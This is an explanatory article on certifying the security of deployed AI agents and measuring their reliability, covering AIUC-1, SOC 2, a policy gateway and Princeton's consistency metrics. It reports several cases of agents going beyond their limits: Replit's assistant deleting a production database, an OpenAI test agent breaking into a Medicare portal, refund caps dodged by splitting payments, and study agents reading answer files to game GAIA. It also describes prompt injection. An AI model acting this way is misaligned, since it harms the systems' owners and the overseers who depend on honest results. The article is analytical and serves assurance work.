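# Security certification and reliability scoring for deployed AI agents: what third parties can and cannot check

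## What is the difference between a secure agent and a reliable one?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a given goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools. While a chatbot can explain a refund policy, an agent can also look up the booking, apply the policy and send the money. Companies that buy or deploy agents increasingly want proof of trustworthiness from a third party, meaning a checker that neither supplies nor buys the agent. The two main forms of proof are certificates and reliability scores. A certificate is a third party's formal statement that a system or organisation meets a published standard, which for agents usually concerns security and the safeguards around the system. A reliability score measures how often an agent fails in ordinary work, how consistently it behaves and how much harm its failures do.

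Security and reliability mean different things, but buyers can easily confuse them. An agent that withstood a thousand attacks will not necessarily treat a thousand customers correctly.

### The thing under test

Both kinds of proof must cover more than the AI model. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model together with "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), gives a longer list of components: model versions, prompts, guardrails, data sources, memory, tools, credentials and permissions,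 any other agents involved, the points at which a human must approve, limits on the size and rate of transactions, monitoring, and the environment in which all of it runs. Together, these are usually called the configuration. AIUC argues that assessing the model alone cannot establish whether a configured deployment has appropriate controls (safeguards that a checker can inspect, such as a permission limit, a log or an approval step). The point is hard to dispute, although AIUC has an interest in it because it has its own standard for agents, AIUC-1.

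An airline might have a customer-service agent that reads passengers' messages, looks up their bookings and issues refunds through a payment tool. Its instructions contain the fare rules. It can approve refunds of up to $200 on its own but must pass larger ones to an employee. If the airline switches to a newer model, raises the limit to $2,000 or removes the employee from the process, the agent has a different configuration, and evidence about the old one may no longer apply.

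### Four refunds that go wrong

Security is how well a system protects confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody changes records or triggers actions improperly) and availability (the system keeps running), above all against people who are trying to break it. Suppose an airline uses an agent to handle complaints, and a passenger attaches a receipt containing a line that reads like a note from the finance department approving the claim. The agent takes the line for an instruction and pays. This is a security failure caused by prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in material the agent should only read.

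Compliance means meeting a stated list of requirements, whether or not those requirements predict good performance. Suppose the airline has agreed to follow a standard that requires a record of every tool call, and an engineer has switched logging off to save money. The agent is then out of compliance, even if every refund is correct. Turning logging back on wouldn't improve its decisions, but it would let someone find the bad ones afterwards.

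Now suppose that nobody attacks and all the logs are running. The agent receives an identical refund request from a passenger five times, grants it three times and refuses it twice. The fare rules allow only one right answer, so the agent was wrong twice if the airline owes the refund and three times if it doesn't. This is a reliability failure. A reliable agent does its ordinary work consistently, even under small disturbances, and its failures are foreseeable and do limited harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) draws much the same boundary, covering behaviour under natural variation and incidental faults but not deliberate attacks.

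A single failure can be both a security failure and a reliability failure. For example, an honest passenger might make a reasonable claim for $600, which the agent should hand to an employee. Instead, the agent finds that the payment tool rejects any sum above $200 and sends three refunds of $200. Security is meant to prevent such unauthorized payments, but this one happened because the agent did an everyday task badly, not because anyone tricked it.

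AIUC works through a similar hypothetical, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. It proposes a list of approved tools, limits on the rate or value of transactions, a record of each tool call and, optionally, human approval for sensitive actions. An independent tester then tries to make the agent act outside its scope. These measures are sensible, but the details matter. The three payments of $200 would get past a cap on each refund but not a cap on the total per booking. Such controls limit the cost of a bad refund but don't make the agent better at judging who deserves one. A checker who confirms that they all work therefore learns little about how often the agent judges wrongly.

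### The worst request and the average one

Security and reliability tests also measure different quantities. If f(x) is the probability that the agent fails when it receives request x, a security tester looks for a request an attacker could send where f(x) is high and the damage serious. Ideally, the tester would find the maximum of f(x) over all the requests an attacker could send. How common a request is in normal traffic makes no difference, because an attacker chooses what to send and can repeat a request that works.

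Reliability is a frequency, so it needs weights. If p(x) is the share of ordinary traffic that consists of request x, then

failure rate = Σ p(x) · f(x),

the sum running over all the requests that the agent meets. The set of weights is the operational profile: the mix of tasks and conditions that an agent encounters in actual use, with their frequencies.

A failure rate is close to meaningless without an operational profile, which describes the mix of requests the agent receives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refund agent fails on 1% of simple requests and 20% of complicated ones, such as a half-used ticket for a family of four. In a quiet month, nine requests in ten are simple, and the failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. When a storm grounds the fleet, half the requests are complicated and the rate rises to 10.5%, even though the agent's configuration hasn't changed.

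An agent can do very well on one measure and badly on the other. If one peculiar phrase always makes the agent pay, and ordinary passengers happen to use it once in a million messages, the phrase adds 0.0001 percentage points to the failure rate, which no realistic trial would detect. But a thief who knows the phrase succeeds 100% of the time. Conversely, an agent may resist every attack that a skilled team can devise and still turn down one legitimate claim in twenty. A test made up of attempts to extract money isn't designed to detect those refusals.

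### When there is no attacker

So far we have separated security from reliability by whether there is an opponent, but the $600 refund showed that this test isn't clean. CAISI ran into the same difficulty. In a January 2026 NIST request for public advice on agent security, it sorted the new risks into three categories. The first is adversarial attack, either during training (data poisoning) or during use (prompt injection). The second is the backdoor, a hidden weakness planted in the model on purpose. The third is the risk that an uncompromised model may still behave in ways that threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. This last category would include the three refunds of $200, since CAISI's examples are models that pursue the wrong objective and models that game their specification, satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

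Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is entirely about that third category. Five researchers sent it in March as their own view, not the university's, and expected most other respondents to write about attacks and backdoors. They argue that unreliability is itself a security vulnerability, and that an agent can be dangerous just because it behaves differently each time it runs, even if its objective is not wrong. They support this with a study that scored 14 models on twelve reliability metrics across more than 500 benchmark runs. Their example is the airline agent that approves three of five identical refund requests, which they describe as inconsistent enforcement of access controls and policies. They also cite a real case from 2024, in which ten journalists asked New York City's government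 chatbot the same question and got different, incorrect answers.

When an agent is inconsistent, a user can sometimes get by repeated asking what would otherwise require an attack. Suppose the airline does not owe the refund, but the agent grants it with a probability of 60% on each attempt, independently of the others. A passenger who asks up to three times will succeed with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, without using hidden text or needing any technical skill.

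The Princeton researchers also object that the familiar cybersecurity frameworks deal with adversaries and do not fully cover internal failures, which are a central concern in aviation, nuclear power and car-making. They say the required standard depends on how the agent is set up. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks may be a useful assistant if a person reviews each action before it takes effect, but the same success rate may be unacceptable if the agent's actions are final.

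CAISI's wording allows some unreliable behaviour to count as a security problem, since an uncompromised model that harms integrity by accident has still harmed integrity. But plenty of unreliable behaviour doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability in any ordinary sense. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund has let a customer down, and if that is a security incident, so is any other mistake. If "security" includes reliability, a buyer could also reasonably expect a security certificate to cover both, when the tester may only have tried attacks. Practice in the field is still unsettled. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), CAISI's own digest of the replies, records wide agreement that agents bring novel security threats and that established cybersecurity practice will need adapting.

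### Three failures nobody provoked

Documented incidents fall at different points along this range. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied for the difference, but Air Canada refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held the company responsible for everything on its website and awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

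Air Canada's chatbot only gave information and took no action, so it was not strictly an agent. Its failure was purely one of reliability, since it exposed no secret and altered no record. The case can't establish a failure rate, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of the chatbot, and one wrong answer could come from a system that is wrong every time or from one that is wrong once in ten thousand.

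Replit's coding assistant did something much closer to a security incident. Rabanser and colleagues recount that it deleted a production database, the live one a working service depends on, although its instructions forbade this. The deletion harmed integrity and availability, as an intruder's attack might. The case also shows why a checker has to look beyond the prompt to the agent's permissions. Denying the agent permission to delete the database works even on a run where the model ignores a written prohibition.

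The clearest overlap so far comes from Australia. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics, according to a company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, local time, the agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then went to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote a small test file.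 OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' unauthorised access to government websites.

For the Australian government this was a breach by an intruder, while from OpenAI's side an agent had exceeded its authority during a routine job, as with the $600 refund but on a larger scale. The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so the episode is poor evidence of how often those products misbehave, but it shows why a failure rate needs to be accompanied by a measure of harm. OpenAI's security team found the intrusion in a retrospective review that covered, in its words, "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Even a thousand such intrusions in a billion runs would be a failure rate of one in a million, which most vendors would gladly advertise.

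No one outside the company noticed the intrusion either. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August and notified the Australian agency on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to establish why the government's own systems had missed it. OpenAI's account also changed. In its September email to the agency, which Information Age quotes, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its later public statement, as IT-Online relays it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

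## What does a security or compliance certificate for an agent show?

Buyers who don't want to rely on a vendor's own account of its agents can ask for a certificate, and vendors now offer several kinds. Fieldguide (2026), a company that sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms, announced in May that it had three documents. One was a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Another was a SOC 2 report, an auditor's opinion on a company's security controls, which corporate buyers routinely demand. The newest was a certificate under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents. In November 2026 FIOR, a British security company, obtained a fourth kind of document, an assessment that grades a list of claims about one product. The four documents cover different things, though a salesperson could present any of them as proof that an agent is trustworthy.

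| Document | What the checker examines | Main evidence | What a buyer may believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A company's system for managing AI | Policies, assigned responsibilities, records of reviews | This company has a working process for governing its AI. |
| SOC 2 report | A company's controls over the services it provides | The auditor's checks of those controls | An auditor found that the stated controls existed and, in a Type 2 report, that they worked over a period. |
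| AIUC-1 certificate | A particular agent and its safeguards | Code, configuration, logs, policies and simulated attacks | At the time of the audit this agent had the required safeguards, and AIUC had tested it. |
| Claims-based assessment | One version of one product | The vendor's evidence for each claim | The assessors accepted these claims about this version, except any they marked otherwise. |

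Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO/IEC 42001 targets the management system and not the behaviour of an agent. If the airline reviews its refund agent every quarter, records that the agent errs too often and assigns somebody to fix it, the airline could satisfy the standard while the agent goes on making mistakes. Accreditation bodies do vet the firms that issue the certificate. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which the Indian accreditation body NABCB uses for this vetting, requires the certifier to sign an enforceable agreement with each client and to keep responsibility for every decision to grant, refuse or suspend a certificate.

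SOC 2 belongs to the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body of US accountants. Strictly speaking, it is an attestation, meaning a signed opinion, rather than a certificate. At the airline, the auditor might check that employees who leave lose their access to the refund system within a day. According to Zeltser, SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. AIUC-1 is meant to cover them. Sigman (2026), who works for the audit firm Schellman, writes in *What is AIUC-1?* that ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company governs AI in general, while AIUC-1 assesses one deployment.

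### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

The July 2026 release of AIUC-1, which AIUC attached to its submission to the Financial Stability Board, has 51 requirements in force, grouped under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Six of the 51 requirements call for third-party tests. Nearly all the rest require the vendor to put a safeguard, a policy or a record in place. Each requirement has core measures, called "shoulds", and supplementary ones, called "mays", such as human approval of sensitive actions.

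The process starts with scoping, in which the vendor says which agent it wants to certify. Sigman notes that companies with several agents usually begin with the riskiest, judged by how much the agent decides alone, how sensitive its data are and how bad a failure would be. This is good practice, but Zeltser objects that the standard doesn't define an AI agent. Each vendor can therefore decide for itself what counts as an agent, and can also choose which tools and data flows the audit covers. The airline could certify the agent that explains fare rules and leave out the one that pays refunds, and a passenger or corporate client who saw the badge on its website would have no way to tell.

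AIUC's staff then collect the vendor's policies, technical documents and test procedures and look for gaps. According to Sigman, they also help the vendor close those gaps by rewriting policies, changing operating practices or building missing safeguards. The whole process, including the audit, takes most companies four to eight weeks.

After the repairs, AIUC's testers attack the agent with simulated prompt injections, attempts to extract data and attempts to provoke unsafe actions. They also look for harmful and invented answers. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports more than 5,000 simulations for ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, and says they were modelled on documented failures. Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, cautions in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that these are not 5,000 different techniques. One kind of attack can appear in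 many versions, for example typed in directly, hidden in a document that the agent reads, or translated into another language. The total also matters less than whether the scenarios fit the agent's tools, since a voice agent and an agent that runs code have different weak points.

When an attack succeeds, the vendor can fix the weakness. B001, the standard's requirement on attack testing, requires the vendor to name a person responsible for each finding, set a deadline based on its severity and track the repair. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from a vendor that holds the certificate, also says that weaknesses are mitigated before the final report. An agent that failed hundreds of simulations at first can therefore end up with the same certificate as an agent that failed none. This is reasonable if the question is whether known weaknesses have been fixed, but it means the certificate doesn't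 rank agents.

An outside auditor also judges whether the vendor meets the requirements. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that AIUC has accredited for this work, lists production code, configuration and logs as the auditor's evidence. This is strong evidence for many requirements. For example, the auditor can check the payment tool's settings for a $200 limit on refunds, and check the logs to see whether the tool enforced it. The auditor writes a report, and AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. The vendor receives the certificate, a badge for its website and the full report. According to Fin, the report contains the test results. A buyer who wants those results has to ask for the report, because the badge doesn't include them.

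An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months. AIUC repeats its technical tests at least every quarter. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lists the certificates in its registry, says legal, operational and technical controls are reviewed annually. Mindgard found no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test, so it is unclear whether the certificate lapses at once or the vendor gets time to fix the problem. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

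### What the "reliability" requirements test

AIUC presents AIUC-1 as a standard for security, safety and reliability. Its reliability part consists of four of the 51 requirements, D001 to D004. Two concern hallucinations, which are statements a model has made up, and two concern tool calls.

D001 requires safeguards against hallucinated outputs. The core measures are to check facts where a mechanism exists, flag doubtful answers and require citations for factual claims. D002 requires the vendor to have outside experts evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every three months. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, an unofficial copy of AIUC's registry, D002 is mandatory for agents that generate text or speech, and the evidence for it is a report of the test results.

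The Air Canada chatbot shows why testing an agent's answers matters more than checking that it has safeguards. Its answer about bereavement fares contradicted the policy it linked to. A tester who asked about those fares and compared the answer with the linked page would have found the error, but one who only checked for a citation would have missed it.

D003 requires safeguards against unsafe tool calls, including the approved tools, transaction caps and logs from AIUC's refund example. The vendor should also check the details of each call before it runs. D004 requires outside experts to test at least quarterly whether the agent can take unauthorised actions, access restricted information or make decisions beyond its scope. The agent that split a $600 refund into three payments of $200 could well fail such a test.

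These are real aspects of reliability, since agents also invent facts and make unauthorised payments when nobody is attacking them. But an agent could meet all four requirements and still judge refunds poorly. If it wrongly rejects a valid claim, it has invented no facts and stayed within its authority. It may not even have called the payment tool, which would leave no call to check under D004. None of the four requires the tester to submit the same request several times, so testing could miss an agent that grants it only three times out of five. They also don't cover small disturbances, such as unusual phrasing or a slow booking system, or whether the agent's failures are foreseeable. Mindgard describes the reliability domain as covering inconsistent outputs and degradation under load, but D001 to D004 mention neither.

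A vendor can choose to have more tested. AIUC-1 requires every vendor to list the risks of its agent, and under requirement C012, outside experts test the high-risk outputs on that list every quarter. An airline that put "refuses a valid refund" on its list would have something close to ordinary reliability tested. But the vendor chooses what to list, and a vendor that suspects its agent of refusing valid claims has little reason to list that risk.

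### Whether anyone measures the failure rate

Under requirements D002 and D004, testers must choose their scope and methods according to the vendor's list of risks, and document the results and any repairs. The requirements don't set a number of tasks, a number of runs per task or a maximum failure rate, and they don't require anyone to publish the results. One performance figure appears in the standard under E004, which covers the approval of changes and gives a 10% shift up or down in the agent's test performance as an example of a change that needs sign-off. This rule can reveal a decline in an agent's performance, but not performance that was poor from the start.

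Individual assessments may still use numbers. In its submission, AIUC recommends that the report on an agent record the acceptance criteria as well as the findings, so a tester could decide in advance that, for example, inventing 2% of answers is too many. That threshold would apply only to one assessment, and another vendor's certificate might use a different one. Public statements don't help a buyer compare the certificates. For example, the ElevenLabs announcement gives the number of simulations but not how many the agent failed.

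Certifiers and vendors often claim more to buyers than this evidence supports. BSI, a certification company, promises in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* to help show that agents are "reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, went further in the Fieldguide announcement, saying that auditors "can now confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Two months later, in July, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board, with Dattani among the contributors, that certification ordinarily indicates conformity with stated criteria. It added that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety, and that the bank using an agent must decide whether the risk is acceptable. The text of the standard supports this more limited account of certification.

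### The accountants join in

*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 19 October 2026) reported that the AICPA had teamed up with AIUC that month on a certification, which the two describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

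Combining the two makes sense because each covers what the other misses. AIUC-1 might show that the refund agent can't reach other passengers' records, and SOC 2 might show that the company controls which of its engineers could change that. But "comprehensive" is a strong word for the result, since SOC 2 doesn't assess the quality of an agent's decisions and AIUC-1 addresses it only through the requirements described above. Unless the partners have added a measurement that neither includes, a buyer of the combined product still won't learn how often the agent gets an ordinary refund wrong.

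The partnership also lends AIUC-1 some authority. Zeltser had noted that ISO/IEC 42001 works through accredited certifiers and SOC 2 has the AICPA behind it, whereas AIUC-1 had only AIUC. But AIUC's own role hasn't shrunk much. In a release dated 4 November, after the partnership was announced, Sensiba still calls AIUC the accrediting body and says AIUC conducts the technical evaluations. Sensiba had earned its full accreditation by auditing Cresta, a customer-service AI company, while AIUC observed.

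### Why a rule is easier to check than a model

FIOR's product is a gateway, software that sits between a company's agents and the systems they use. The gateway checks each action an agent requests against the company's policy and blocks any that the policy doesn't allow before they run. According to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, the policy can include 45 or more constraints on matters such as scope, rate, time and network.

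NCC Group, a test facility approved by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, assessed version 26.2 of the gateway. Its assessors evaluated 72 security claims, by FIOR's count. For each claim, they review the vendor's evidence and mark the claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. They marked none as unmet or resting on an assumption. The one doubt was that FIOR hadn't shown that people with disabilities could securely install, use and maintain the product.

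An assessor can work through a gateway claim by claim because it consists of fixed rules. For the airline, such a rule might be:

allow the refund if (the tool is on the approved list) and (refunds on this booking, including this one, total at most $200); otherwise block it.

A checker can read the rule, try $200.00 and $200.01, and know how it applies to every other amount. The gateway always handles a request the same way, whether it comes from a model that has misread the fare rules or one that an attacker has taken over. The checker must also confirm that all payments pass through the gateway and that the agent can't edit the rule, but an engineer can check both by inspecting the code and configuration.

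The model behind the agent has no such line to read. Its decision depends on the whole conversation and may change from one run to the next, so a checker can only try a sample of requests and count the results. A rule can check the amount of a refund, which is a field in the request, but whether the airline owes it is a judgement about tickets, dates and circumstances. The airline needs an agent because a fixed rule can't make that judgement in every case.

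Biometric Update explains that the type of assessment behind FIOR's result examines whether a product can protect itself, not whether every advertised function works or whether the product stops all harmful behaviour by agents. So although the assessment raised doubt about only one of 72 claims, it doesn't prove that the gateway blocks the right actions. It also isn't a certification, and it applies only to version 26.2. The detailed report is still useful to a buyer who reads it, because it contains a discrepancy that a badge wouldn't show. FIOR says that no information leaves the customer's own systems, but the report documents outbound connections to a control service that FIOR hosts, without specifying what data they carry.

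### Who checks the certifier?

The most serious criticism of AIUC-1 concerns how it is run rather than what it requires. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificate makes available. The security researcher Zack Korman, whose argument Zeltser reports, sees a conflict of interest at every step. Because AIUC sells certificates, it gains from writing requirements that customers can meet, and because it sells insurance, it gains when they pass its tests. One can add that AIUC also helps customers close gaps, so it tests safeguards that its own staff helped to design, and a poor result would reflect on their advice.

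Vendors also have influence, since they choose the scope and the auditor. Zeltser warns that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have already damaged SOC 2's credibility. He compares AIUC's position to that of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings.

The vendor also picks and pays the checker under ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, so they share AIUC's issuer-pays problem. AIUC differs because it fills so many of the other roles itself. Under ISO/IEC 42001, one body writes the standard, another accredits the certifier, and the certifier is responsible for its own decisions. AIUC does have outside auditors, the first of which was Schellman. But Schellman (2026) describes its part as collecting evidence, reporting and giving guidance on certification, while AIUC tests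 the agent and issues the certificate, so the evidence about how the agent behaves under attack comes from the company with the most to gain from a pass.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance corrects the incentive, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money. When the company launched, its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates a financial reason to reduce risk and that insurers can require customers to take certain steps. This is a good argument about whichever company pays the claims. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* uses it to support compulsory liability insurance, because insurers would be putting their own capital behind their assessments.

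But AIUC doesn't seem to pay the claims itself. Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, writes that AIUC acts as an underwriting agent and isn't a licensed insurance carrier. An underwriting agent designs the policy, sets the price and earns a commission, while a licensed carrier issues the policy and is liable for the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one of the carriers AIUC works with. Mindgard sells its own tests, so it isn't neutral, but its account fits AIUC's announcement about ElevenLabs, in which AIUC credits "leading insurers" with offering the cover.

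Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor pays AIUC $50,000 for certification and then buys insurance for $100,000 a year, of which AIUC keeps 15%. AIUC earns $65,000 by certifying the AI agent. If the AI agent later causes a $1 million loss, the carrier pays it. AIUC may lose a bonus, because insurance agents like AIUC can receive extra commission when claims are low. It may also lose the carrier's goodwill, which could be severe because AIUC would have no policies to sell if every carrier withdrew. AIUC therefore has something at stake, but far less than the claim, and a carrier may leave only after several bad years.

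A carrier has a stronger reason to be strict because the $1 million is its own money, but how strict it can be depends on what it knows. AIUC says the simulations produce the risk profile that insurers need, which suggests that the carrier relies at least partly on tests by the company that earns the commission. The founders' argument would be much stronger if the carrier ran its own tests or hired a separate firm to run them.

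AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance. It also warned that reliance on a small number of assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's simulations all miss the same weakness, every agent with its certificate may have that weakness.

### Does a certificate tell good vendors from bad ones?

Even a certificate with narrow contents could be a useful signal if careful vendors obtain it more easily than careless ones. Let g be the share of vendors with sound controls, a the probability that a sound vendor ends up with the certificate, and b the probability that an unsound vendor does. Then the probability that a certified vendor is sound is

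g·a / (g·a + (1 − g)·b).

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 70% of vendors are sound and 95% of those get certified. If only 10% of the unsound vendors are certified too, a certified vendor has a 96% chance of being sound, well above the 70% a buyer could have assumed without a certificate. If 60% of the unsound vendors are certified, the chance is 79%, which is not much better than 70%. The certificate's value therefore depends mostly on how often the certifier rejects unsound vendors.

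The probabilities a and b also depend on who applies. A well-known vendor with satisfied customers may not bother to get certified, while one that buyers distrust may badly need the certificate. If 30% of sound vendors and 50% of unsound ones obtain it, a certified vendor has only a 58% chance of being sound, so the certificate should make a buyer more suspicious.

Nobody can fill in these values for AIUC-1 yet. The natural test is to compare incidents or insurance claims among certified agents with those among similar uncertified ones, but there is little history to compare. The standard dates from 2025, and ElevenLabs, the first company with a policy based on it, announced its coverage in February 2026.

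SOC 2 is older. In March 2026, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous exposé, accused the start-up Delve, which helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other compliance documents, of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions that audit firms merely approved. Corporate Compliance Insights describes the accusers as former customers who worked from a leaked internal spreadsheet. They say that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical.

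Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that the allegedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The similarity of the reports doesn't settle the matter, because auditors legitimately reuse descriptions of their methods. Matching test results from hundreds of different companies would be much harder to explain.

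If the accusation is true, b was close to 1 for Delve's customers, and their reports carried almost no information about their security. Buyers apparently hadn't noticed, although comparing two or three reports from different vendors might have raised questions. Inc. reports that several clients, including Wispr Flow and Lovable, announced they were moving to rival platforms. IANS Research adds that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable.

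## How is the reliability of an agent measured?

None of the certificates in the previous section requires anyone to report how often an agent fails at ordinary work. The simplest way to measure this is to give the agent a set of tasks and count how many it completes. Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, produce a single score this way, typically from one attempt, or run, at each task. The score is useful, but agents with the same average score can behave very differently.

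### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose an airline tests two refund agents on the same ten requests. Agent A gets the same eight right on every run and the other two wrong. Agent B has an 80% chance of getting each request right, independently on every run. Both have an average success rate of 80%, so a passenger who sends one of the ten requests at random has a 20% chance of getting a wrong answer from either agent.

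The airline should still prefer A. Once it learns which two requests A can't handle (perhaps both involve half-used tickets), it can send those to an employee and leave the other eight to A. It can't divide the work this way with B, which may handle a request correctly on Monday and get the identical request wrong on Tuesday.

One measure that separates the two is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k runs, averaged over the tasks. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, used it in 2024. pass^k is easily confused with the older pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. The table also includes outcome consistency, which is explained below.

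| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 1.00 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

B's pass@5 is nearly perfect and clearly better than A's. That measure suits a programmer who can generate five versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. An airline can't make five decisions about the same refund and then choose the best, so pass^5 is more relevant to it.

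Even an agent that succeeds on 99% of runs has only a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. In their submission to CAISI, the Princeton University researchers estimated that autonomous work in critical infrastructure will probably require success rates between 99.9% and 99.999%, and said that no current agent comes close.

### What the Princeton researchers tested

Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure the differences that an average hides. They looked at how engineers assess reliability in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, and found the same four concerns in each: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into twelve metrics for agents, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The final version of their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI,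 Google and Anthropic.

The models worked on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and each has one short correct answer. The group used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer-service representative, who talks to a simulated passenger and can change bookings or issue refunds. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the right state. The group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

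Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. Where possible, the group set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. The group acknowledges that an agent that works best at a higher temperature may therefore be less consistent in practice than in this study.

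Some of the airline results may rest on less evidence than the paper describes. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google gives success rates of 82.1% and 71.8% on the airline tasks for two Gemini models. Three runs of 26 tasks could produce those figures, with 64 and 56 successes out of 78, but five runs could not. Discarded runs might explain this.

The group also had to stop its agents from cheating on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the agents could open a folder containing the correct answers, and many went directly to websites that host copies of them. The researchers removed the answers from the folder and blocked the common sites before producing the final results.

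The newest model in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, dates from May 2026. According to the tracker, the group hadn't yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, and in late November the tracker still listed the same 15 agents. The results therefore exclude models released since May and all models from other companies, including those that anyone can download and run. Each agent was tested with only one set of supporting software per benchmark.

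### Does the agent do the same thing twice?

Outcome consistency is the metric that distinguishes A from B. If p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed, and there are T tasks, then

outcome consistency = (1/T) · Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

A task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all runs fail, and 0 if half the runs succeed. Agent A scores 1 on all ten requests, while B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

This formula replaces a faulty one in the preprint. The old formula, which Princeton University's *Methodology* page sets out, compared the spread of the results with the largest spread possible at the same success rate. When a task can only succeed or fail, those two spreads are always equal, so any task with mixed results scored 0, whether the agent succeeded three times out of five or four. The metric therefore measured only the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. Four readers independently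 reported the mistake, and scores from the preprint aren't comparable with the corrected ones.

The corrected formula still overstates the consistency of inconsistent agents when there are few runs. An agent that flips a coin on every request should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.20 because some of the flips will agree by chance. With five runs, agent B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36. The expected excess on a task is 4p(1 − p)/K, where p is the true probability of success and K is the number of runs. The score is meant to describe the observed runs rather than estimate an underlying probability, which is defensible, but a buyer should compare two consistency scores only if they come from the same number of runs.

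Three other metrics cover how the agent works. Two compare successful runs of the same task. The first measures whether the agent used the same types of action equally often, and the second whether it used them in the same order. Suppose the refund agent looks up the booking, checks the fare rules and pays the refund on one run, but checks the rules first on the next. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. The order scores 0.33 because two of the three positions would have to change to make the lists match. The third metric, resource consistency, measures how much the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs.

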